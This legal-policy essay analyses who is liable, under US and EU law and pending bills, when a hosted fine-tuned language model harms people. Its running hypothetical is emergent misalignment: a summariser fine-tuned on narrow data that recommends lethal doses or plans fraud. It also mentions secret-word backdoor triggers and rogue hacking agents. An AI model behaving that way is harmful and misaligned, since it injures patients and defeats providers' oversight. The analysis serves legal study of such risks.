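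| Contributory infringement, United States | Fails without intent | Still fails if it merely continues the service |
| Aiding a malicious customer | Usually fails for lack of knowledge | Much stronger if it keeps running the model |
| Negligence | Depends on the general risks of fine-tuning | Depends largely on how it responds |

Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, an American host can keep its immunity from copyright damages by removing infringing material that a rights holder identifies. The Court in Cox stressed that the Act provides only a defence, so a host that ignores a notice isn't automatically liable. Sotomayor warned that internet providers now have little reason to comply. The Act doesn't apply to a dangerous medical answer, so a host's legal reason to act on one has to come from ordinary negligence law.

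The report gives the provider a strong reason to check. Before it, the provider could say that any of its thousands of fine-tunes might be faulty and that it couldn't study each one closely. Afterwards, it knows which model to examine and what to look for, so checking takes little work, and that model is much more likely to cause harm than the average fine-tune.

Checking a model still takes more work than comparing a picture with Ultraman. If the model gives the dangerous answer 6% of the time, a provider that asks the question ten times will see nothing wrong 54% of the time. It needs to ask 49 times for a 95% chance of seeing the answer. It should also use the publisher's template. A provider that asked once and closed the complaint would have a poor defence if another patient were hurt the next week.

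Some reports will be mistaken, and a competitor could send false ones to get a rival's product suspended. Clinics might also lose a useful tool while the provider investigates. A short suspension is probably reasonable even before the provider has confirmed the fault if the report involves a possible lethal dose, but the provider can test first if the complaint is about tone. The Hangzhou court refused to order the removal of all Ultraman material, which suggests that the provider could sensibly suspend only the suspect model and leave the customer's others running.

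The exception is models that may share the fault, such as versions saved earlier in the same training run and later models built on the faulty one. The provider can identify these from its own records and test them too. It should stop serving a faulty model but keep it as evidence.

Many complaints will never reach the provider. A doctor who sees the publisher's name on the tool will complain to the publisher, which may not realise that one strange answer could mean the whole model is faulty. If the publisher doesn't pass the complaint on, it takes on more of the blame for later injuries, and the provider can fairly say that nobody told it. That excuse would be less convincing if the provider, like the Ultraman platform, had no obvious place for outsiders to complain.

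## The European Union's Product Liability Directive and AI Act

A patient injured in Europe may soon have an easier claim than one injured in the United States. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable for injuries caused by a defect, even if the manufacturer was careful. A business that substantially modifies someone else's product can become its manufacturer, but only if it makes the change outside the original manufacturer's control. Fine-tuning on the provider's own computers almost certainly doesn't meet that condition, so a publisher that supplied bad data would probably share liability with the provider. The EU's AI Act separately determines who has to satisfy the regulators.

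### A deadline that Austria will miss

The Product Liability Directive requires EU member states to change their own laws. It entered into force on 8 December 2024 and gave them until 9 December 2026 to do so, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while a 1985 directive still covers older ones. With a few exceptions, states may not make their versions stricter or more lenient.

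Austria is late in transposing the directive. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung* on 4 December that the government had not yet put a bill before parliament, although consultation on a draft had ended on 12 November. In general, one private party can't sue another directly under a directive that the state has failed to transpose, so a patient in Vienna would at first have to rely on Austria's existing product liability law. Courts must interpret that law in line with the directive as far as the law's wording allows.

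A fine-tune of an older model may still fall under the new rules. GPT-4.1 reached the market in 2025, but under the directive's recitals (its explanatory preamble), a substantially modified product counts as new when somebody makes it available again. Some customers of OpenAI and Microsoft will be able to fine-tune older models after the deadline. A search tool that the publisher launches after that date is a new product anyway.

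### Software is a product, but information isn't

The directive treats software as a product whether it is installed on the user's device, runs in the cloud or is provided as a subscription service, and it treats an AI developer as a manufacturer. This settles much of the question Judge Conway faced in Garcia, where she had to separate an app's design from the ideas in it before she could call the app a product.

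However, the directive doesn't treat information as a product, so it doesn't cover the content of an e-book or a media file. The publisher and the provider could both argue that a wrong dose is information. The EU's Court of Justice held in Krone (2021) that inaccurate health advice did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. In *OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU*, Bertuzzi (2024) expects AI companies to cite Krone, but points out that the case was much simpler and didn't involve a component.

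The patient could reply that a newspaper prints what a person wrote, whereas the model produced the wrong dose when it ran. The European Parliament and Council say in the recitals that software can cause damage "through its execution", and that a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. That description fits emergent misalignment well, but less so if the model accurately summarised a paper that was wrong.

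The provider would probably be a component maker even if it persuaded a court that it only supplies a service. The directive doesn't cover services as such, but a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions is a "related service", which counts as a component of the product. The publisher's tool can't summarise anything without the provider's answers.

Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage.

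| What a bad answer leads to | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A wrong dose injures a patient | Yes |
| A chatbot's user develops a medically recognised depression | Yes |
| Faulty code destroys a family's photos, and recovering them costs money | Yes |
| Faulty code destroys a clinic's records | No, because the data are professional |
| An investor loses savings in a Ponzi scheme | No, because the loss is purely financial |
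| A model falsely accuses someone of a crime | No, unless it causes one of the covered kinds of damage |

Januschewsky notes that the new rules also remove the €500 that claimants previously had to bear for damage to property. The exclusion of financial loss matters more for fine-tuned models, many of which advise people about money. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand would likewise owe compensation if the agent injured somebody but not if it lost their money.

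### The publisher and the provider are both manufacturers

The publisher is the manufacturer of the search tool because it had the tool built and put its name on it. It is also liable for harm caused by any defective component it chose to integrate, so it cannot defeat the patient's claim by proving that the fault lay in Microsoft's model. A clinic that fine-tuned a model for its own use could also be a manufacturer, since the definition includes businesses that make products for themselves.

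The provider is liable as the manufacturer of a component if the model was defective and made the tool defective. The patient doesn't have to show that the provider helped to design the tool, as they would under the second part of the American component-parts rule. If the provider is based outside the EU, as the largest ones are, the patient can also sue its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

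Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects. Whether a large AI company's release of open weights is non-commercial is debatable, since the company may earn money from related services.

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the public is entitled to expect. Courts have to consider how people will foreseeably use it, the needs of the people it is for, and any ability it has to learn after its release. They also consider when it left the manufacturer's control, though a hosted model may never leave it. Andrew Tettenborn, a law professor Bertuzzi interviewed, wonders what safety people can expect from a program that learns by itself. The question is easier to answer for a medical summariser that recommends poison,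 because nobody expects that, even if doctors may expect an occasional omission.

### Whether a hosted fine-tune is outside the provider's control

If the publisher's data made the model malicious, the provider would like the publisher to replace it as the model's manufacturer. That can happen only if the fine-tuning was a substantial modification made outside the provider's control.

Where product safety law sets no threshold of its own, the directive calls a modification substantial if it does both of these things:

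- It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Emergent misalignment clearly increases the risk. It is less clear whether the change was unforeseen, because a company that sells fine-tuning should expect customers to change how its models perform. Since 2025, a good risk assessment should also have covered broad misalignment. If the provider's assessment covered it, the modification may not be substantial, in which case the provider remains the manufacturer. If not, who counts as the manufacturer depends on whether the fine-tuning was within the provider's control.

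A manufacturer has control over a modification if it makes the change itself, or if it authorises or consents to someone else making it. The definition also mentions the ability to supply updates. It is unclear from the definition whether a manufacturer needs both powers, although the recitals treat either as enough. A hosted provider has both, because it accepts the training job, runs it on its own machines and can later update or withdraw the model.

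A provider that charges for training and carries it out has done much more than make it technically possible to integrate a component. The provider could still cite a recital under which a manufacturer doesn't consent to integration merely by making it technically possible, but that recital deals with connecting products to one another.

The provider has a better argument when the customer is malicious, because it never agreed to train a model for fraud. That may defeat the claim that the provider consented to the modification, but the provider still performed it. Even a malicious customer's model is therefore probably within the provider's control.

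Some in industry object to the concept of control. Scévole de Cazotte of the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform told Bertuzzi that it ignores how software keeps developing and how much depends on the way people use it. His objection has little force for a hosted model, though it is reasonable for a program that runs on a buyer's computer and receives an occasional patch.

The most detailed study of the subject is *The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Philipp Hacker, a law professor in Germany, and Matthias Holweg, a professor of operations management at Oxford. They argue that the company that made the original model isn't liable if only the modified version misbehaves, but they assume in a footnote that the company no longer has any control over the modified model and has instructed its users adequately. A hosted provider still has some control over the modified model, so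 their conclusion applies mainly to models whose weights the customer has downloaded.

The definition of control causes a problem even for downloaded weights, because it includes authorising a modification, and open licences expressly allow people to modify a model. On a literal reading, every permitted fine-tune of an open model would remain within its developer's control, and hardly anyone who fine-tuned one would become the manufacturer of the modified model. The legislators are unlikely to have wanted that, and a court would probably look for the developer to have some real power over the change.

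On that reading, if a customer fine-tunes GPT-OSS on Amazon's machines, the modification is outside OpenAI's control, and Amazon is a strong candidate to be the new manufacturer, perhaps together with the customer.

### Defences for a product that never leaves

Like New York's Robinson rule, the directive gives a defence to a manufacturer that can show the defect probably didn't exist when the product reached the market. But the manufacturer loses this defence if the defect comes from software, an update or a substantial modification within its control. A hosted provider therefore can't rely on showing that the original model behaved well.

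The provider's best defence may be that a component maker isn't liable if the defect in the finished product comes from that product's design, or from instructions its manufacturer gave the component maker. The provider could argue that the training file was the publisher's instructions. This is convincing if the file contained wrong doses and the model repeats them. It is less convincing for broad misalignment, because the publisher asked for a summariser and the provider's training method turned narrow examples into a general change of behaviour. A court might still accept the defence, since the bad examples did cause the change. The defence would not be available if the court saw the model as the whole product because the publisher's tool does little more than display its answers.

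A manufacturer is also exempt if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what the manufacturer itself knew. *Nature* published the insecure-code experiment eleven months before the new rules start to apply, so a provider can hardly use this defence for emergent misalignment in general. The defence might still cover a fault that no known test can detect, such as bad behaviour that only a secret word triggers. It may also take into account knowledge that emerges while the manufacturer still controls the product, in which case a provider would have to follow new research for as long as it serves a model. Member states can keep existing laws that rule this defence out, and can exclude it for particular kinds of product.

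A customer who becomes the manufacturer of a modified open-weight model has a defence if the defect is in a part that the modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply to a car with new brakes and a faulty seat. In a neural network, a small change to the weights can influence any answer, so the customer would usually have to show that the original model made the same mistake.

Two more rules make the directive stricter than most American law. A manufacturer can't avoid liability for a defective product just by listing every conceivable side effect, so the warnings that might protect a provider after *Liriano* would help less in Europe. Someone else's contribution to the harm also doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability to the patient. The provider would owe the full amount even if the doctor carelessly failed to check the dose. If the model was defective, the provider also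 couldn't treat a malicious customer as a superseding cause. Only the fault of the injured person, or of someone for whom they are responsible, can reduce the award.

### Getting the evidence, and doing without it

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But if the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as long as the disclosure is necessary and proportionate and trade secrets are protected. This can include new documents compiled from the defendant's existing records, so a court could probably order Microsoft to produce a readable history of the publisher's training job. It is less certain that a court could order Microsoft to run a thousand new questions through both models, since that would create new evidence.

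The directive doesn't regulate disclosure by companies outside the case. A patient who sued only the publisher might have trouble getting the provider's test results, which is a good reason to sue both from the start.

The court must presume that a product is defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court has ordered it to disclose.
- The product breaches a mandatory safety rule that exists to prevent this kind of damage.
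- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. A summariser that recommends poison might qualify, but one that gives a believable wrong dose probably wouldn't. Once the patient has established a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused any damage typical of it.

A wider presumption applies when proof would be excessively difficult because of technical or scientific complexity. The patient then needs to show only that a defect, or its link to the injury, is likely. The recitals list machine learning as an example of such complexity, and a claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. An expert's comparison of the two models would probably be enough if it showed that fine-tuning had made the dangerous dose far more common. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions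 with evidence.

Hacker and Holweg describe this as a far-reaching reversal of the burden of proof for machine learning, while the recital says the rule is meant to avoid such a reversal. The recital seems more accurate, because a patient still loses if they can't show that anything was likely. Christiane Wendehorst, a law professor in Vienna, called the rule a "loose cannon" in her interview with Bertuzzi because it is hard to predict how national courts will use it.

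### Who pays in the end

If both companies are liable, joint and several liability applies throughout the EU, whereas in the United States the rules vary by state. The company that pays can then try to recover money from the other under national law.

Neither company can use a contract to limit or exclude its liability to the patient, and member states can't cap the amount. The two companies can still agree which of them ultimately pays. The directive allows a business that integrates a small software maker's product to waive its right to recover compensation from that maker. Bertuzzi suggests that large AI companies may demand similar waivers from their customers. The directive doesn't extend this protection to large companies, so the effect of such a waiver would depend on national law, and a small publisher could end up paying for a defect in a large company's model.

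The patient has three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. This helps someone who learns only later that a fine-tuned model wrote the summary. The right to sue normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear. A substantial modification restarts this longer period for the modified product.

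### Who has to comply with the AI Act

The AI Act imposes duties that regulators enforce, but it doesn't itself compensate the patient. Developers of general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For the most powerful models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, developers must also evaluate and reduce dangers and report serious incidents. The Act calls the company with these duties a "provider", and a customer can also become one.

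The Act doesn't say when fine-tuning gives the customer that status. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) says it does so only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. A customer who gains the status has to document only the modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case the heavier duties apply as well.

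For hosted fine-tuning, though, the first question is who made the modification. According to a footnote in the guidelines, this must be assessed case by case, and control over the model's weights may be an important factor. The footnote's example is fine-tuning through a provider's interface. The hosting company controls the weights, so it may count as the modifier. If it is both the modifier and the model's original developer, the customer does not become responsible, however much computation the fine-tuning uses. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), further training by the original developer or on its behalf is always part of the same model's lifecycle. Control is central to both the guidelines and the directive, although the guidelines concern regulation and the directive concerns compensation.

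If the customer is the modifier but stays below the threshold, the guidelines don't specify who must keep the documentation up to date. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) infers that the duty stays with the original developer, even for changes it didn't make. The Act doesn't oblige customers to report their changes, so Orrick advises developers to require this by contract. A hosted provider needs these reports less because it already has the training file.

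There may be an exception when the customer sells the modified model under its own name. Hacker and Holweg would apply it to a company that called its version "PromptCompany-GPT", but not to one that used an invented name such as "UnicornGPT". The rule is easy to follow but has little to do with how dangerous the model is, since a misaligned summariser is equally harmful under either name.

The publisher can also acquire duties for its tool, as distinct from the model inside it. A business that modifies a system in a way that makes it high-risk under the Act may become the provider of that system. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank report, adds that this can involve the original provider in supporting the customer's compliance.

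These duties can still affect a claim for compensation, because breach of a mandatory safety rule can create a presumption of defect. The patient will therefore want to know which company had to follow which rule. Bertuzzi gives the example of an AI company that fails to tell its business customers about a model's relevant limitations.

### A thousand papers and a third of 10^25

The one-third threshold is so high that an ordinary customer will never reach it. For large language models, the guidelines estimate the number of operations in training as

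*C* ≈ 6 × *P* × *D*,

where *P* is the number of parameters, or weights, and *D* the number of tokens (words and word fragments) the model trains on. Suppose the medical publisher has 1,000 papers of 5,000 tokens each and makes three passes through them. That is 15 million tokens. On a model with 100 billion parameters,

*C* ≈ 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^7 = 9 × 10^18 operations.

Developers of closed models seldom disclose how much computation they used to train them. If the publisher can't know or estimate the figure, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other models. The publisher's fine-tuning job is about 370,000 times too small to reach the first threshold, which would take some 370 million papers instead of 1,000. It is about 3,700 times too small to reach the second.

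The European Commission accepts that few modifications may meet the criterion today and describes it as mainly forward-looking. It reasons that a customer who uses this much computation will probably change the model significantly. That seems right, but it doesn't mean that a smaller job can't do the same. On a model of the same size, the insecure-code training would probably take even less computation than the publisher's job.

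The guidelines call the threshold "indicative", so a small but dangerous modification could still count. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says that customers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, when they exceed the one-third threshold. The high threshold is still useful because without it, thousands of small businesses would have to produce paperwork for models they had barely changed, and most of that paperwork wouldn't make anyone safer.

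### Adding an assessment of consequences

Hacker and Holweg cite emergent misalignment as a reason why computation can't be the only test. They consider treating every fine-tune as substantial unless thorough testing shows that the risks haven't changed, but think this would burden small businesses too heavily. Their alternative is a two-part test, which they call compute and consequence scanning:

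1. If the modification used more than a third of the original training computation, the modifier becomes the legal provider.
2. If it used less, the modifier examines who could be affected and how. If this "consequence scan" finds a major risk, the modifier still becomes the legal provider.

The scan draws on failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to rank possible failures by how severe, frequent and easy to notice they are. Well-curated industrial data would usually pass, but even a small file full of hate speech would fail. In one example, a company trains a model on news reports about misconduct, and the model then falsely accuses a law professor of a crime. Under this approach, that modification would count as substantial because a scan of the data should have revealed the danger.

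This is a better criterion than computation alone for a customer whose data are visibly risky. It would help less with emergent misalignment, because a publisher that scanned its abstracts would probably list wrong doses and missing side effects as risks, not broadly malicious behaviour. Only a test of the finished model would reveal that behaviour. On a hosted service the provider could run the test, which weakens the objection about the burden on small businesses.

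They also want a company that becomes the legal provider under the AI Act to automatically become a manufacturer under the liability directive. They reason that the AI Act is the more specific safety law, so its definition of substantial modification should apply to both laws. This would make the two laws consistent, but it depends on courts also accepting their test. Under the Commission's threshold, almost nobody who fine-tuned a model would become its manufacturer through modification. The directive's own definition doesn't mention computation, and a court could reasonably apply it as written.

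They also propose a voluntary repository where developers could deposit original versions of their models, so that an expert could later check whether the original had the same fault. If a developer had deposited nothing, a new law could presume the fault was in its model until the developer proved otherwise. The repository would help a patient harmed by a fine-tune of GPT-4o once OpenAI retires the model.

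### What was lost with the AI Liability Directive

The product liability rules do not cover people whose only harm is financial or reputational. Such people have to sue under national tort law, which usually requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make these claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant showed that a defendant had breached a duty of care, courts could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI system's output.

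The Commission withdrew the proposed directive in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. The patient with a physical injury loses little, because the product liability directive offers similar help. The falsely accused professor loses more, since he may have to prove, without the proposal's help, that the customer or the provider was careless. Hacker and Holweg expect this to be difficult and sometimes impossible when several companies contributed to the model. The proposal would have made fault easier to prove but wouldn't have created new duties, so an investor whose national law gives no claim for purely financial loss would still have had none.

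National courts can fill part of the gap. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions if it knew of them and failed to act. Hacker and Holweg think the same principle covers language models and the businesses that fine-tune them. A German claimant might also sue over a breach of the AI Act, because German law allows damages when someone breaks a statute that protects individuals.

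Several members of the European Parliament want the proposal back. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist member, discuss the gaps left by its withdrawal, including the difficulty of assigning responsibility when several companies work on one system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that four days later, the parties that support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen argued about the proposal in the full chamber. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", and the Green Kim van Sparrentak asked for a liability act that also covers testing and development.

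The centre-right member Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. She had led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus on AI, which simplified the Act and has applied since 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Her argument is stronger on preventing harm than on compensating the people harmed. A regulator can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but none of that money goes to the person the model injured.

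## The AI LEAD Act and other American legislation

The United States has no federal counterpart to the European directive, so an injured patient depends mostly on tort law that judges developed for machines. Members of Congress, campaigners and California's legislators have drafted more specific rules. None of the main texts would end a hosted provider's liability merely because a customer had fine-tuned the model. Under the most detailed federal bill, a careless customer is more likely than the provider to avoid liability.

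### What the AI LEAD Act counts as a modification

U.S. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* on 29 September 2025. It would let injured people sue AI companies in federal court under national product liability rules. The bill would treat every AI system as a product. It defines a "developer" as anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an AI system, and a "deployer" as anyone who uses or operates one. Microsoft produces the fine-tuned summariser, so it would be a developer, and the medical publisher would be at least a deployer.

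The patient could sue a developer for careless design, for inadequate warnings, for breaking an express promise about the product, or for selling something defective and unreasonably dangerous. The last claim carries strict liability, so the developer could not defend itself by showing that it had taken care. Durbin and Hawley's bill defines design to include the choice of training data, fine-tuning, testing and "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". Emergent misalignment fits that phrase closely, and a provider could hardly argue that a malicious summariser has no design fault just because nobody designed it to be malicious. The bill also covers financial and reputational injury, so an investor who joined a Ponzi scheme on a fine-tuned model's advice would have a claim.

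A customer's fine-tune matters if it is a "substantial modification", meaning a deliberate change by a deployer that meets two conditions:

- The developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated the change when the product left its control.
- The change gives the product a different purpose, use, function or design from the one the developer originally intended or tested.

A deployer who makes such a change is liable as if it were a developer. The original developer avoids strict liability only for harm "solely caused by" the change, and this exception doesn't cover claims over careless design or warnings. *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, from the law firm Leake & Andersson, interprets this as the only exception to strict liability.

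Hosted fine-tuning does not meet the first condition, because the provider advertises the service and runs every job. The provider can therefore still be held liable. The publisher made no substantial modification, so it could ask the court to dismiss it from the case. The judge would have to agree if the developer was in court and able to pay, unless the publisher had intentionally misused the model. Even if the publisher had trained the model on abstracts full of wrong doses, Microsoft might be the only defendant left in the patient's federal claim.

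A court could probably avoid this strange result, because the publisher's search tool is itself an AI system. That makes the publisher the developer of the tool as well as a deployer of the model. The patient could then sue the publisher for choosing its training data carelessly. But Durbin and Hawley don't explain how the dismissal rule applies to a company with both roles, so much depends on whether the judge treats the tool and the model as one product or two.

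A malicious customer would be liable for intentional misuse. The provider would usually remain liable too if the patient could prove a defect or carelessness, because harm is rarely caused "solely" by the customer when the provider trained the model and generated the answers.

Where both companies are at fault, the bill makes each jointly and severally liable "for the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct". This wording is confusing because joint and several liability normally has no such limit. If courts enforced the limit, the patient couldn't collect a bankrupt publisher's share from the provider. The bill makes a deployer liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, but it has no matching rule for an insolvent deployer. The patient would need that rule here, because the publisher is small and the provider is very large.

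According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill doesn't prescribe steps companies must take when developing AI. A jury would still have to decide whether reasonable care includes testing each fine-tune.

The bill would apply to any suit filed after it became law, even if the injury happened before then, which the National Law Review says raises concerns about due process and fairness. The bill tracker WTFVote's *AI LEAD Act* lists the latest action as referral to the Judiciary Committee on the day of introduction, and another tracker, PolicyRisk, still listed the bill as "introduced" at the end of August 2026. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes first. Hawley could reintroduce it, but Durbin is retiring.

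### Two model bills for the states

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful AI, published two model bills in July 2026 for state legislatures to adopt. Neither binds anyone until a state enacts it.

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would treat a frontier model as a product, even when a company delivers it as a service, and its developer as the manufacturer. It defines a frontier model as one that can handle at least two kinds of mental task and could cause death or serious harm if it ran without meaningful human control.

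A customer would replace the developer as manufacturer only after a "substantial alteration". The developer would have to prove that the customer changed the model's abilities, behaviour or risks in a way the developer couldn't reasonably foresee, and that the change was the legal cause of the harm. The institute doesn't count "routine fine-tuning" as a substantial alteration, nor any change that the developer "knew or should have known the release would enable".

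These exclusions leave a hosted provider with few arguments. It might argue that training on 6,000 pieces of insecure code isn't "routine", a word the institute doesn't define. But a provider should have known since 2023 that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, and since 2025 that training on insecure code can make a model broadly harmful.

The publisher could also be liable. The institute makes everyone in the model's "value chain" jointly and severally liable for harm from a defective model if their own conduct was a proximate cause. The chain runs from design and training through fine-tuning to deployment, and excludes only people whose contribution was too remote. It would include Amazon when Amazon hosts OpenAI's GPT-OSS. When dividing the loss, courts would consider how much each company contributed to the defect and what it could find out about the model's behaviour. For broad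 misalignment, both considerations put more of the loss on the provider.

The model bill also comes close to imposing a duty to test fine-tunes. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether the developer tested it again after fine-tuning, and whether its safeguards could reasonably withstand the removal of safety training. Developers would have to keep test results and logs for six years. If a developer couldn't produce them, the court could infer that they were unfavourable. A provider that kept only a pass or fail verdict, as Microsoft does, would take a considerable risk.

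A provider's best defence may be an exemption for models "designed and deployed exclusively for a single, well-defined task", which seems to describe a summariser. The patient could reply that the institute judges a model by what it can do, and that a summariser that can plan a fraud is not limited to a single task.

The second text, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), imposes strict liability on frontier developers without proof of a defect, but only for catastrophes. It sets the threshold at 100 deaths, 500 people with substantial injuries, more than $1 billion in property damage over a year, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. One wrong dose would fall far below this threshold, but the institute counts deaths and injuries across all of a developer's models over twelve months, so the combined harm from the same fault in many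 customers' medical tools could reach it.

This second bill keeps the base model's developer liable after someone fine-tunes the model. A customer that isn't itself a frontier developer has no obligations under the bill, though other law still applies to it. The table compares the three texts, assuming the patient can prove whatever defect or carelessness each requires.

| Who fine-tuned the model, and where | AI LEAD Act | Model product liability bill | Model catastrophe bill |
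|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer, on the provider's computers | Provider liable; customer perhaps liable for its own tool | Both liable | Provider alone |
| Malicious customer, on the provider's computers | Usually both | Both, unless the provider proves the change was unforeseeable | Provider alone |
| Customer that downloaded open weights | Original developer probably still liable if its licence allowed the change | Original developer still liable if the change was routine or foreseeable | Original developer, for foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release |

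The last row differs sharply from New York's rule for altered machines, which would probably protect the developer of an open-weight model.

### California's statute and the bill Newsom vetoed

California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, rules out an AI system's autonomy as a defence. According to the website Humanoid Liability, the law covers companies that develop or modify AI and anyone who uses it. Defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen the harm, that they took ordinary care or that the injured person shares the fault.

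So ordinary tort law still determines the provider's liability after a customer fine-tunes the model. The provider can also still make its stronger argument, that the publisher's data caused the harm.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, dealt with fine-tuning directly. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. A fine-tuned copy would have remained the original developer's responsibility unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. If it met both conditions, whoever fine-tuned the model would have become a developer with duties of its own. The publisher's job takes roughly 9 × 10^18 operations, less than a three-millionth of the bill's compute threshold.

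Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it regulated models by size and cost when, he argued, smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous. The insecure-code experiment, published five months later, supported that argument. It also supported the bill's provision that would have kept the original developer responsible for cheap fine-tunes.

### A shield when a doctor uses the model

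The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would give developers legal immunity when licensed professionals use their tools. It hasn't become law. PYMNTS reports that a developer could claim the immunity only if it published its key design specifications and a model card, a document describing a model's abilities and limits. Professionals such as doctors could then use that information to decide how far to trust the tool.

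This could defeat the patient's claim against the provider, because a licensed doctor read the summary before acting on it. The fine-tune would make that protection harder to justify. GPT-4.1's model card doesn't describe how training on the publisher's file changed the model, so a doctor who read the card carefully could still be misled. If Congress wanted to offer such protection, it would make more sense to require disclosure about each fine-tuned model, including its safety test results.

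Federal law could also stop states from adopting stricter rules. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a 269-page House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working on a duty of care for AI companies that would also override state AI laws. The Future of Life Institute's bills would be more vulnerable to such a law than an ordinary negligence claim would be, because the bills single out AI.

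A third draft, from Senator Marsha Blackburn, would give both developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026), the draft would override some state rules but let states provide stronger protections. Of the three, it most clearly implies shared responsibility for a fine-tune. None has become law.

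### The hearing of 30 September 2026

Most of the recent activity in Congress concerns AI agents that hack other people's systems. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Hawley argued that AI systems are products and that their makers should pay if they build them recklessly. According to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026), he had announced a bill the previous day that would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment. Both would face criminal penalties for hacking. His Republican colleagues Rick Scott and Joni Ernst were more concerned about falling behind China, while Democrats called for mandatory safety standards.

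Hawley is working on the bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, with the Democrat Chris Murphy. Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced it by early October. Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* on 1 October that they had, but a day later LaCasse still described it as a plan in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

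The bill would divide liability between reckless design and reckless deployment, but fine-tuning doesn't fit neatly into either category. A publisher that supplies a bad file is helping to design the model, although it thinks of itself as a user. Recklessness is also harder to prove than carelessness, since it normally means ignoring a known serious risk. A provider that had read the research and skipped testing might count as reckless, but most publishers would not. The bill is also about hacking, so it wouldn't help a patient who received a wrong dose.

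Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, went further at the hearing. LaCasse reports that he recommended strict liability for both developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes death or serious physical injury. A week later, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Its effect on fine-tuning would depend largely on whether "developer" includes the customer who supplied the data.

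The White House prefers to rely on existing law. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who holds that safety is best guaranteed when creators are liable "for what they build and generate". On a hosted service, the customer helps build the model by fine-tuning it and the provider generates the answers, so Bessent's principle could apply to either.

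### Paying for harm that care doesn't prevent

Strict liability is the most disputed idea in these proposals. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction*, compares it to the rule that a tiger's keeper must pay for any injury it causes, however good the cage. The Future of Life Institute argues that frontier AI is dangerous in the same way because reasonable care can't remove the risk. It adds that victims can't prove carelessness when a few companies hold the evidence.

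In the Hand formula example, each fine-tuning job caused $200 of expected harm, and a $70 test prevented $80 of it. A provider would run the test under either negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, it would owe nothing for the remaining $120, which the people who got hurt would bear. Under strict liability, assuming every victim sued and won, it would pay the $120 too and presumably add it to the price. For the riskier medical jobs, the remaining harm was $1,200 a job, enough to make some small publishers give up.

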